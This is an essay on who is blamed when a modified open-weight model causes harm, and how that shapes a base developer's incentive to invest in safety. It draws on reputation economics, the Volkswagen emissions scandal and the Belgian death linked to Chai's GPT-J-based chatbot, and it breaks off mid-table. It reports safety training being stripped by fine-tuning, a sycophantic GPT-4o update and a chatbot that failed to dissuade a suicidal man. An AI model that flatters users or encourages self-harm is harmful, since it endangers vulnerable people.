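# Who is blamed when a modified open-weight model misbehaves, and what that does to the original developer's reasons to make it safe

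## Open-weight models, their derivatives, and how reputation could reward safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. People publish or sell many altered versions. When one of these does harm, the public could blame the organisation that trained the original, whoever altered it, the company that offered it to users, or the site that distributed it. Developers have reason to consider how much a scandal could damage them when they decide how much to spend on safety, so they have less reason to spend if someone else would take the blame.

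### Weights and what publishing them allows

A model's weights are numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Nearly everything the model can do depends on its weights, so anyone with a copy of them in effect has the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the scientific evidence, but copying its weights costs almost nothing.

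Developers give the public different amounts of access to their models. Google kept its Flamingo model in-house. Midjourney lets people use its image generator through its own service. Anthropic does the same with Claude and also sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running elsewhere. OpenAI lets customers train GPT-5 further without giving them the weights. All of these models are closed, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training data and code private, and some, including Meta, attach licence conditions.

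Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company, a small team adapt it to a language that large firms neglect, and outside researchers examine it for faults. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers in a July 2026 letter not to prohibit open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

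### How people make derivatives

A derivative is a model made by changing another model, called the base model. The working definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) requires the new model to reuse the base model's weights; borrowing only its architecture or code does not count. A derivative therefore starts with whatever the base model learned, including its faults.

The most familiar method is further training, or fine-tuning. The maker trains the finished model on new examples, such as medical notes, adjusting its weights until it handles that kind of material better.

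An adapter is a lighter alternative. The maker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to work alongside them. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common type called LoRA, in which the maker inserts small matrices into selected layers of the model, producing a file compact enough for small devices. Most of the generative models examined in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) rely on adapters of this sort. Because an adapter works only with its base model, anyone who uses one is also running that model in full, which makes it harder for the base developer to call the result somebody else's product.

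Merging needs no new training. In its simplest form, the maker computes a weighted average of several models' weights, hoping to combine their skills. Because a merged model has several parents, even its makers may have trouble saying which one a fault came from. Merged models can also be merged again. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traced the 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family back to one release by the Chinese company Alibaba, and some of them came from several rounds of merging. Many makers also compress models, storing the weights less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware.

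Safety training makes a model decline harmful requests or lack harmful abilities. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, gives racism, weapons and drug-making as typical subjects that developers try to steer their models away from. This training changes the model's weights, so a person who can edit the weights can undo it. Some makers of derivatives do this on purpose, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists thousands of the resulting models.

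Others weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's safety training. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. A company that checks only whether its new model does the job would not notice that its protections had weakened.

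### The four parties

Four kinds of organisation or person help bring an open-weight model to its users. The base developer trains and publishes the original model. A fine-tuner trains it further to make a derivative. A deployer offers a model or derivative to users, usually under its own brand. A model hub stores and distributes models that others have made. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai is another.

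The same party can both fine-tune a model and deploy it. In an example from *AI Supply Chains* (2025), one organisation trains a language model, and the maker of a healthcare app fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals and uses it in the app. A patient who gets dangerous advice from the app knows the app's name but may well have never heard of the organisation that trained the model, or of the hospitals.

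The parties themselves often know little more, because each has a limited view of the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. Scholars of AI accountability call this limit the "accountability horizon", as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains. With open weights, the parties can see even less, since a fine-tuner may download the file and never deal with the base developer. Documentation often doesn't fill the gap. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* surveyed Hugging Face when it already held over 1.5 million models, and fewer than 30% of them named the model they came from.

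Dividing the work also makes it harder to say who caused a given harm, because a risk may arise only when one party's model is combined with another party's data or software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this "accountability fragmentation" and proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. That standard is sensible, but it gives mixed answers for a base developer, which contributes enormously, since the derivative would not exist without its model, but knows little about what happens after release and has almost no control over it.

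### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a closed model keeps control because every request passes through a service that it runs or has approved. It can monitor and limit use, investigate abuse, close accounts, change the safeguards and withdraw the model; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives much the same list. Companies have used these powers. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

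Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare that episode with another OpenAI release, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

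Each of the closed developer's powers fails or weakens once the weights are public. A base developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, as the US government agency NTIA noted in its study of open weights. It has no accounts to close. It can ask a hub to take down a dangerous derivative, which will put off casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it somewhere else. A fix protects only the deployers who install it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he said, while others let you take it home and do as you like with it.

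The base developer has to take its safety measures before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, put more effort into safety training, or open access in stages. The Chinese company Z.AI staged access to GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model first and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations. According to Tse and colleagues, safety training is the only protection that continues to apply once the weights are out. They consider filters and monitoring software useful additions for honest deployers, but say anyone else can switch them off.

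The contrast between open-weight and closed developers is less sharp in practice. Users also trick closed models into misbehaving, and customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API can override its safeguards. Many base developers run their own public service alongside the published weights, and they have the same control over that service as a closed developer would. A closed developer cannot promise that no harm will occur, but it can respond when harm does occur, and the public can fairly expect it to.

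### The commercial argument, and the worry about derivatives

Many people in the industry believe that the market pushes developers towards safety. They argue that a company whose model leaks customers' data, embarrasses them or does harm will lose customers and its good name, so a company that wants to make money will make its models safe. One commenter in *ceselder's shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, wrote that research on getting AI systems to follow instructions without damaging the user's interests or the company's reputation already pays for itself commercially. Someone replied agreeing only "to an extent". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assumes this pressure exists when it warns that people who steal model weights would escape the "reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that encourage leading companies to deploy their models safely.

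Even for closed models, reputation is a limited incentive for safety, because customers punish only the harms they notice. But when a chatbot that carries its developer's name does something appalling, the reputational damage falls on the company that decided how much to spend on preventing it.

When a derivative causes harm, the party blamed may not be the one that could have prevented it. Like the thief in the passage on stolen weights, a fine-tuner who publishes a safety-stripped derivative under a pseudonym has no brand to lose. The deployer has a brand, but did not train the base model and may not understand its weaknesses. The base developer could have made the model harder to misuse, but can say, with some justification, that somebody else altered it. Blame may be spread so thinly across these parties that none bears the full cost of the harm, and each spends less on safety than it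 would if it did. Tse and colleagues regard it as an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

Economists have begun to model the problem. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy assumes that the provider's does not, because the provider does not fully control what the agencies do with its model. The provider still has a reason to spend on safety, since agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it captures only part of the value it creates and so may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. How a given liability is divided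 between the provider and the agencies does not affect this spending, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees.

That mechanism depends on a fee. A base developer that gives its weights away cannot charge more for a safer version, and cannot pass a cost back to people who pay it nothing. In Tsoy's brief treatment of open-weight models, total spending on safety is generally lower, but this follows from an assumption that nobody upstream adds to the open model's baseline safety, so it is weak evidence about what real developers do. The analysis also covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not catastrophes. If an open-weight developer gains anything from a reputation for safety, the gain has to come from elsewhere, for instance from customers of its own hosted service who have read about the scandal.

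For reputation to reward a base developer for safety, then, five things have to happen in sequence:

1. A derivative does harm, and the harm becomes public.
2. Somebody traces the derivative to its base model.
3. The public, the press or customers put some of the blame on the base developer, instead of leaving all of it with the fine-tuner, the deployer and the hub.
4. That share of the blame costs the base developer something it values, such as sales, staff or political goodwill.
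5. More spending on safety before release would have prevented the harm, or made it less likely, in spite of what the fine-tuner did to the weights.

If any of the five links breaks, the reward disappears. The developer also has to judge all five while it can still change the model, so the blame it expects matters as much as the blame it eventually receives.

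## The economics of a shared reputation

Customers who cannot tell one derivative from another may judge all of them by what they have heard about the base model. Economists call a reputation that several producers share a collective reputation. Champagne growers and Swiss watchmakers have them. Economic theory explains why producers who share a reputation often do too little to protect it, and why in some conditions sharing makes them more careful. The makers of derivatives are also independent producers who depend on one name, but one party, the base developer, did most of the work for all of them.

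### Tirole's model

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published in a journal in 1996) gives what Tirole believed was the first formal account of collective reputation. In his account, a group's name matters only when outsiders know each member's record imperfectly. Customers who knew every member's record exactly would ignore the group, and if they knew nothing about individual records, no member would gain by behaving well.

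In the model, each supplier meets a new customer in every period. The customer can offer a valuable job, where cheating does great damage, or a minor job, where it does less. Some suppliers never cheat, some always cheat, and the rest, the opportunists, cheat when they gain from it. Customers only sometimes learn that a supplier has cheated before, and they cannot tell a newcomer from a supplier that has been in business for years. Some suppliers leave each period and newcomers replace them.

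An opportunist who cheats gains an extra amount, G. From then on each new customer has some chance, x, of finding out. A customer who finds out offers only the minor job, worth b to the supplier, instead of the valuable one, worth B. In the simplest version, x stays the same however often the supplier has cheated, and an opportunist stays honest if:

G < δ × x × (B − b)

Here δ is a number below one that reduces the weight of future income, because the supplier prefers money now and may not be in business next period.

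The inequality assumes that customers give the valuable job to suppliers with clean records, but whether they do depends on how the other opportunists behave. In an invented example, 30% of suppliers are honest, 10% are dishonest, 60% are opportunists, and half of those who cheat still appear to have clean records. If the opportunists stay honest, about 95% of the suppliers who appear clean will do honest work, so customers can reasonably trust them. If the opportunists cheat, only 46% will. Customers may then offer everybody the minor job, so a clean record earns nothing and opportunists have no reason to keep one. Either state can sustain itself in the same population.

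One bad period can push a group permanently from the good state into the bad one. If cheating briefly becomes so profitable that every opportunist does it, veterans are left with spoiled records and lose little by continuing to cheat after the temptation passes. Customers cannot distinguish newcomers from veterans whose cheating went unnoticed. If the veterans leave slowly enough, newcomers face suspicion for so long that they do better by cheating too, and the next generation meets the same suspicion. Tirole shows that the bad reputation can outlast everyone who earned it, and that a one-period crackdown may do nothing to repair it.

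The equivalent newcomer among open-weight developers would be a company that publishes its first model after a run of scandals involving other companies' models. If buyers already distrusted open-weight models as a class, the company would earn little by being careful. This extrapolates from Tirole's work on corruption and the quality of firms' products.

A group that can expel its members can discourage poor work. In another version of the model, buyers know a firm's average quality but never learn which worker made their item, just as car buyers don't know who assembled their car. The workers share the firm's earnings, and the firm dismisses those it catches doing poor work. Workers take care because they want to keep a well-paid job, which is worth more when the firm has a better reputation. But a firm that has let its standards slip may have to dismiss everyone, including honest workers,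 to recover.

A base developer has little power of this kind. It can refuse to let a fine-tuner use the model's name or sue over a breach of the licence, but it cannot take the weights back.

### When sharing a name weakens effort, and when it strengthens it

The obvious danger of a shared name is free-riding, where a member saves on quality and relies on the good name that others have built. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, weigh this against a benefit. Customers learn almost nothing about a producer that sells very little, so a small producer has little reason to invest in quality. If it joins a common brand, customers can judge the brand by all of its members' products, so they form a firmer opinion and a good record becomes worth more to each member.

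In one model of a brand shared by several producers, a capable producer can invest to raise the chance that its product turns out well. Customers base what they pay next time on how many of the brand's products turned out well. If the brand can monitor its members and expel those who don't invest, a larger brand always creates a stronger incentive to invest. If it can't, each member's own results become a smaller part of the record as the brand grows, and beyond a certain size nobody invests.

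In the paper's numerical example, the incentive to invest becomes too weak once a brand has more than five members. Investing costs 0.14, on a scale where a good product is worth 1 to the customer, and raises the chance of a good product from 40% to 95%. A producer on its own would gain only 0.12 by investing, so it does not. In a brand of two to five members, each member invests, and the incentive is strongest with three members, at 0.19.

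Free-riding would do as much damage in a large brand as in a small one if investing guaranteed a good product, because one bad product would then prove that the brand had not invested. This exception does not apply to safety training, because even carefully trained models sometimes misbehave. Families of derivatives, such as Qwen 2.5-7B's, with 143 models, are also far larger than the brands in the example, so a fine-tuner in a family of that size can expect its own care to have almost no effect on the base model's reputation.

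Restaurant chains show both effects. Fishman and colleagues cite research suggesting that belonging to a chain encourages restaurants to be more hygienic than independent ones, but that franchisees invest less in hygiene than outlets the chain owns. A chain can inspect its franchisees' kitchens, but a base model's developer cannot inspect its fine-tuners' work.

A shared name can also help by keeping customers from becoming too certain about a firm. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, compare two firms with separate brands to two firms that share one. Each firm is either competent or incompetent, only a competent firm can improve its product by investing, and customers remember the last two results. A firm with its own brand may stop trying when its record is spotless, because one more success adds little, or give up when its record is ruined. Under a shared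 brand, customers can't be sure which firm produced which result, so their opinion is less likely to become extreme and the next result still matters.

Sharing a reputation helps firms that start with a good name in industries where a good result proves expertise, as the paper suggests it does for watches or software. It helps firms that start with a poor name when a bad result proves incompetence, as with screws or basic clothes.

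Both results hold only if firms do not care too much about future profits. Firms that look further ahead are tempted to let their partners repair the shared reputation. In the expertise case, the proof covers firms that value next period's profit at no more than a third of this period's. Neeman and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable where firms make investment decisions infrequently. It fits AI developers badly, since many release a new model within months of the last and must already be thinking about how customers will receive it.

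The kind of news that reaches the public also matters. *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) mainly studies markets where outsiders hear about successes and seldom about failures. Its example is wine, where critics tend to report the bottles they like. A producer whose quality the critics recognise gets the full price, and the others get a price based on the average quality of their group's unrecognised products. A producer invests in quality when the cost is no more than e × (1 − μ), where e is the chance that critics notice good quality and μ is the group's price on a scale from 0 to 1.

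Free-riders lower the group's price, which gives producers more reason to stand out. The most efficient producers therefore work harder than they would under their own names, where they could rely on a good reputation. When producers' costs are spread evenly, pooling them under one name gives a better overall result than separate names, regardless of how much critics notice. The most efficient producers would still earn more alone, so they leave unless the group rewards them, for instance with bonuses funded by membership fees.

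AI safety usually makes the news when it fails, as when a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, and not when a chatbot declines to. Fleckinger and colleagues also analyse markets where outsiders notice poor quality rather than good, and give the Volkswagen emissions fraud as an example. In these markets a producer invests to avoid losing the group's price, and does so if its cost is no more than e × μ, where e is now the chance that outsiders notice poor quality. The incentive is stronger when the group has a good reputation and disappears when it has a bad one, so a group can get stuck with nobody investing, as in Tirole's model.

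In the paper's example with evenly spread costs, even a small chance that outsiders will recognise good quality rules out that outcome. Publishing passes as well as failures from independent safety tests could have a similar effect on modified models, although the paper is not about AI. If outsiders are equally likely to notice good and bad quality, the group's reputation affects what its members earn but not how hard they try.

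### When safety pays for a base developer

In most of these models, each member makes its own product and supplies nothing to the others. Fleckinger and colleagues describe a closer match to the open-weight case, a 2023 model by Volker Nocke and Roland Strausz in which one "global player" contributes to every product and local partners complete them. When customers' experiences are pooled, local partners are tempted to free-ride, but customers also learn more about the global player's effort. If customers learn enough this way, the shared brand is worth having, which may be part of why franchises exist.

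A base developer is in a similar position, and a simple condition describes its choice. Considering its reputation alone, it pays for a safety measure if:

blame share × loss if blamed × fall in the chance of harm > cost of the measure + lost demand

The loss if blamed is what the developer would lose if the public held it solely responsible. The blame share is the fraction of that loss the developer can expect to bear, allowing for the chance that nobody traces the derivative to its model. Lost demand covers users and fine-tuners who move to a rival because the safer model refuses too many harmless requests. The condition leaves out legal liability and any wish the developer has to do the right thing.

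In an example with invented numbers, a derivative has an 8% chance of causing a scandal, and extra safety training of the base model would cut that to 3%. If the developer alone were blamed, it would lose $200 million. The training would cost $4 million and drive away $2 million of business, for a total cost of $6 million.

If the developer bears all the blame, the training avoids an expected loss of $200 million × 5%, or $10 million, and is worth buying. If the developer bears a fifth of the blame, the avoided loss falls to $2 million, which is too little to justify the training. The training is worth buying only if the developer expects to bear more than 60% of the blame.

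Unlike the provider in Tsoy's model, the developer has no fee to recover its share through, so the size of that share can determine whether it has reason to make its model safe.

A small share of the blame can give a base developer as strong an incentive as full blame for a single product, if enough derivatives use its model. A fine-tuner's safety work protects one product, while the base developer's spending benefits every derivative that keeps the safety training. With a fifth of the blame and the same risks, three such derivatives would bring the expected saving to $6 million, which equals the cost, and ten would bring it to $20 million.

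The multiplication is rough because the harm from scandals does not simply add up. The tenth may harm a developer less than the first, once the public expects them. A run of scandals at one developer might also do more damage than the same number spread over several companies.

A more serious difficulty is that the multiplication works only for derivatives that keep the safety training. If the fine-tuner removes it, the training no longer reduces the chance of harm, so it saves the developer nothing, however much blame the developer receives. A derivative without safety training may also be the one most likely to cause a scandal. Suppose a developer has 20 derivatives, again with invented numbers. Nineteen are ordinary products, and safety training cuts each one's chance of causing a scandal from 0.2% to 0.1%. The twentieth has had its safety training removed and has a 30% chance of causing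 one.

If the developer bears a fifth of the blame, ordinary safety training saves it $0.76 million across the 19 ordinary products, far less than the $6 million the training costs. The developer also expects to lose $12 million over the product whose safety training was stripped out, and ordinary safety training does nothing to reduce that loss. To reduce it, the developer would have to buy training that survives a fine-tuner's attempt to remove it, if such training exists.

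A base developer that runs its own public service also bears the full blame for what happens there. In the first example, a service with the same risk would be enough to justify the training, and the derivatives would benefit at no extra cost. But the developer could instead protect its service with filters and monitoring, which the derivatives would not inherit. If those were cheaper than the training, it would have less reason to change the weights.

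### The Volkswagen emissions scandal

Researchers can measure how far blame spreads through a group. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 Volkswagen and Audi diesel cars with software that made them appear to meet emissions limits when tested, though they polluted more on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception two days later. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) examined how the scandal affected the other German carmakers in the United States, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, which the agency had not accused. German carmakers had used "German engineering" in their American advertising, so buyers had reason to think of them as a group.

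BMW's total sales would not show the damage, because drivers who gave up on Volkswagen had to buy something else and many would consider a BMW. Their purchases raised BMW's sales while any loss of reputation lowered them.

The researchers first used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the other German makers' sales growth after the scandal with the change for non-German makers. They used monthly sales from January 2011 to August 2016 and excluded the Volkswagen Group. The German makers' growth fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. For non-diesel vehicles alone, it fell by 8.4 points, so a general move away from diesel cannot explain the result.

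This comparison suggests that there was damage to the other German makers' reputations. Volkswagen's customers were more likely to switch to another German car than to a foreign one, so without that damage the German makers should have done better than the rest. The comparison does not give the size of the damage, because non-German makers also gained some of Volkswagen's customers.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers modeled which cars American households choose and why, using sales figures and surveys in which buyers named the car they had bought and the one they had most seriously considered instead. They estimated that the scandal lowered the value consumers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057, and on the Volkswagen Group's own vehicles by $3,057.

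The researchers then applied these changes to the 2014 car market, keeping prices fixed. The loss of reputation alone would have cut the other German makers' annual sales by 34.6%, or about 245,000 vehicles. Customers leaving Volkswagen would have raised those sales by 11.0%. Including a tiny effect from diesel, sales would have fallen by 23.5% overall.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate behind the $2,057 is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the main version of the model, although it is significant at the usual 5% level when the researchers summarise the versions of each car differently. The net fall of 23.5% is more than twice the 9.2-point gap in sales growth. The two methods measure slightly different things, but a difference that large is a reason to treat the 34.6% cautiously.

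Buyers may have suspected BMW and Mercedes-Benz of cheating too, in which case they were reacting to more than a shared name. Bachmann and colleagues argue against this. The university tests that led to Volkswagen's exposure had included a BMW, which passed. Google searches for Volkswagen rose sharply after the news, while searches for BMW and Mercedes stayed at their usual level. On Twitter, negative posts about Volkswagen also rose sharply. The share of positive posts about the other German makers fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the share of negative posts about them hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence, though a buyer can feel suspicious without searching or posting.

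The study's most important implication for a base developer is that the parties do not divide a fixed amount of blame. Volkswagen took the blame for its own fraud, yet innocent companies still lost about two-thirds as much value per car as Volkswagen did. A scandal could similarly damage a fine-tuner, a deployer and a base developer, and their shares in the payoff condition could add up to more than one. The base developer's incentive to make its model safe might therefore be stronger than the phrase "divided blame" suggests.

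The result may not carry over directly to open-weight models. Car buyers knew that BMW was German, whereas the user of a derivative may not know which base model it was built from. BMW was also a rival of Volkswagen and did not supply the part that failed. The sales data end less than a year after the scandal, so they cannot show how long the damage lasted. The researchers measured buyers' behaviour and did not examine whether any carmaker spent more on emissions controls afterwards.

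The study also shows why losing reputation does not always lead firms to behave better. BMW could not have prevented Volkswagen's fraud by spending more on its own engines. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that firms may invest too little in a shared reputation, because each one bears only part of the damage it does to the group.

When a fine-tuner strips out a model's safety training and causes a scandal, the original developer may lose customers over a harm that more of the same training would not have prevented. If the developer expects this to happen often, it could protect its reputation more reliably by keeping its next model closed than by making its next open-weight model safer.

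## The Chai chatbot death and the makers of GPT-J

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had taken his own life after talking with a chatbot for six weeks. The chatbot ran on a derivative of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the small research group EleutherAI. La Libre named GPT-J that same day, but EleutherAI received very little of the blame.

### The man and the app

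La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) calls the man Pierre and his widow Claire to protect their two young children. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. About two years before his death, he began to worry obsessively about climate change. He withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could solve the problem. During a difficult period the year before, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment.

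Claire knew that Pierre was talking to a chatbot named Eliza, but she read the conversations only after he died. La Libre's journalists read them too, and found that Eliza hardly ever contradicted him. It told him that his wife and children were dead and that he loved Eliza more than Claire. He proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet. According to *We will live as one in heaven*, a report by the national news agency Belga, he told Eliza about his suicidal thoughts and it did not try to dissuade him.

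Claire is convinced that Pierre would be alive if he had never used the chatbot, and the psychiatrist he saw from time to time agrees. But Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, concluded in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit…* (2023) that the published extract showed at most that the chatbot did not stop Pierre. The family's intermediary had refused to answer his questions about Pierre's psychological history and medication. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, thought the chatbot may have contributed, but he called the causality "murky" and stressed that Pierre was already vulnerable. The chatbot's share in the death therefore remains uncertain, but the widow's account was enough to start a scandal.

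Pierre was using Chai, an app made by the start-up Chai Research. Its users choose a character to talk to, such as "possessive girlfriend", or create one by writing its first message, some facts for it to remember and a prompt that shapes the conversation. The company did not market Chai as a mental health app. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reports that Eliza was the name of the default character, but that users had created other Elizas. The press reports do not establish which one Pierre talked to.

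### From GPT-J to Eliza

EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group that wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's closed language model, and give the result away. In 2021 it released GPT-J, which has about six billion parameters. *GPT-J 6B*, the model card EleutherAI wrote for people downloading the model, describes one kind of training, in which the model learned to predict the next piece of text in the Pile, a large collection that EleutherAI knew contained profanity and other offensive language. GPT-J had no safety training for Chai to remove.

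EleutherAI warned in the model card that GPT-J could produce offensive content unexpectedly, and recommended that a person curate or filter its output before release. Nobody can do that for an app that answers millions of messages as they arrive, so a company running one has to rely on automatic filters.

Chai's engineers described their own contribution in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), published the same month as La Libre's report. They started from a version of GPT-J already trained further on novels. It was on Hugging Face under the account hakurei, which Chai does not use for its own models. The engineers preferred fiction because training on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland.

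They then trained a second, smaller model to predict which replies users would find engaging. They judged engagement from users' behaviour instead of paying people to rate replies. Depending on the rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, did not ask for a replacement, or gave it a high star rating. The app then generated several possible replies to each message, four in one set of tests, and sent the one the smaller model scored highest.

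In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the number of people who kept using the app by more than 30%. The company told Vice that it had fine-tuned its model repeatedly and used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which adjusts a model's weights towards replies that people prefer. The method in the paper is simpler because it selects among replies without changing the weights. OpenAI had used RLHF to make ChatGPT better at following instructions, while Chai used feedback to keep people talking. Chai's scores did not separate replies that comfort a lonely man from replies that deepen his obsession, since both can keep him talking.

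The character was added last. Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert who met the family, looked into the community that wrote characters for the app. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), an interview with La Libre, she said that these users could give a character traits such as jealousy and import extracts from human conversations. Eliza's exclamation marks and remarks such as "Work sucks" made her suspect that somebody was having fun at Pierre's expense. This is weak evidence of deliberate manipulation, because a model trained on novels could have produced such remarks without anyone's help. If a user did write Pierre's Eliza, though, that person shares responsibility for what it said.

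### Where the blame went

Most of the blame went to Chai. Vice named the app in its opening sentence, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, filed seven reports under the title "Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot". Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice, "It wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for this tragic story", because Chai had optimised the model to be more emotional, fun and engaging. A company under attack usually has reason to blame its suppliers, so his statement is fairly good evidence that Chai shaped the chatbot's behaviour.

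The Belgian government did not settle on who was to blame. Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, spoke to the family and called the death a grave precedent. He said the immediate task was to identify who was responsible, and that "content publishers" could not avoid their own responsibilities. That term fits Chai better than EleutherAI, but the only AI product he named in the reported remarks was ChatGPT.

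Several accounts linked the case to ChatGPT, which was not involved. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) named GPT-J and EleutherAI in its text, but its headline blamed ChatGPT. The article also mentioned OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT can give harmful answers. La Libre's introduction said Eliza used "ChatGPT technology", although its interview with De Ketelaere identified GPT-J. The error also reached the OECD's incident monitor. In the entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*, an AI-generated summary names GPT-J, but the AI-generated explanation below it refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot".

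Like BMW after the Volkswagen fraud, OpenAI suffered for something it had no part in. Journalists probably wrote "ChatGPT" because it was the chatbot their readers knew. OpenAI could not have prevented the death by making ChatGPT safer, so this kind of blame gives nobody a reason to spend money on safety.

EleutherAI mostly appeared in the coverage as a technical detail. The article *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband's Suicide* wrongly said that EleutherAI had created the app's bots. Marcus corrected the headlines about ChatGPT but wrote that the chatbot "was GPT-J", without mentioning Chai's changes to the model. De Ketelaere came closest to criticising open release itself. She objected that people could get an open-source version of such a model and copy it endlessly, but she mostly criticised the start-up and the people writing characters for its app.

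A base developer's reward for safety depends partly on people tracing a derivative to its base model and then holding the base developer responsible. In the Chai case, journalists easily traced the chatbot to GPT-J, partly because Chai made no secret of it, but they did not hold GPT-J's developer responsible. Better labelling of derivatives would have made no difference here.

### What the scandal cost, and what changed

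Chai first responded by adding a crisis message. Its other co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on it after hearing of the death. When a conversation turned unsafe, the app would now display a helpful text underneath, as social networks do. He supplied a screenshot of the feature working, but Vice's reporters tested the app and found that it still gave dangerous information about suicide when explicitly asked.

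In June 2023 the company published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), which sets out a programme of safety-oriented training, moderation and audits. It reports that the app typically handled two million conversations a day. The app was therefore still busy three months after the scandal, but without a comparable earlier figure, we can't tell whether Chai lost users. De Ketelaere thought that reputation constrained some companies more than others. She said that OpenAI and Microsoft could not do whatever they liked, whereas Eliza came from a start-up that wanted to make money from companion chatbots.

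EleutherAI changed GPT-J's model card on 29 March 2023, the day after La Libre's report, according to the public edit history in EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* (2021). EleutherAI now wrote that GPT-J was not a product in itself and could not be used for "human-facing interactions". It added that the model had not been fine-tuned for uses such as commercial chatbots, and that it would not respond as ChatGPT does because it had not gone through RLHF.

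The timing suggests the edit was a reaction to the death, but the editor gave no reason beyond "updated the use section". The same person had helped write a card for another EleutherAI model that February, according to the history of EleutherAI's *gpt-neox-20b* (2023), so the edit may have been routine. It did not change the weights, and it would not clearly have ruled out Chai's use, because the new text warned against deploying GPT-J "without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", and Chai had fine-tuned it.

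EleutherAI now lists safeguards that survive fine-tuning among its research projects. Concern for its reputation should encourage this kind of work, but the group's interests explain it better than fear of another scandal. EleutherAI described AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on when it defended its early releases. It attributes its broader research agenda to the release of large models by other organisations, and its account of its own history does not mention the death. EleutherAI gave its models away and became a formal non-profit only in early 2023, so it had no paying customers for GPT-J who might leave.

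### Whether the blame was fair

The case against Chai rests on its control over the chatbot. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, a philosophical paper that opens with the Belgian death, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they cannot fully control what their chatbots say. They reason that companies choose a chatbot's initial personality, can restrict the chatbot, and can monitor and update it after release. Chai could do all of this, but EleutherAI could do none of it once Chai had a copy of the weights.

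Chai's own experiments show how much its choices mattered. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, gave each new user one of five versions of the chatbot, all descended from GPT-J, and counted how many users returned after 30 days. Some versions had further training on replies that users had edited to their taste. An automatic classifier scored the safety of 10,000 replies from each version.

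| Version | Safety score | Users returning after 30 days, compared with the first version |
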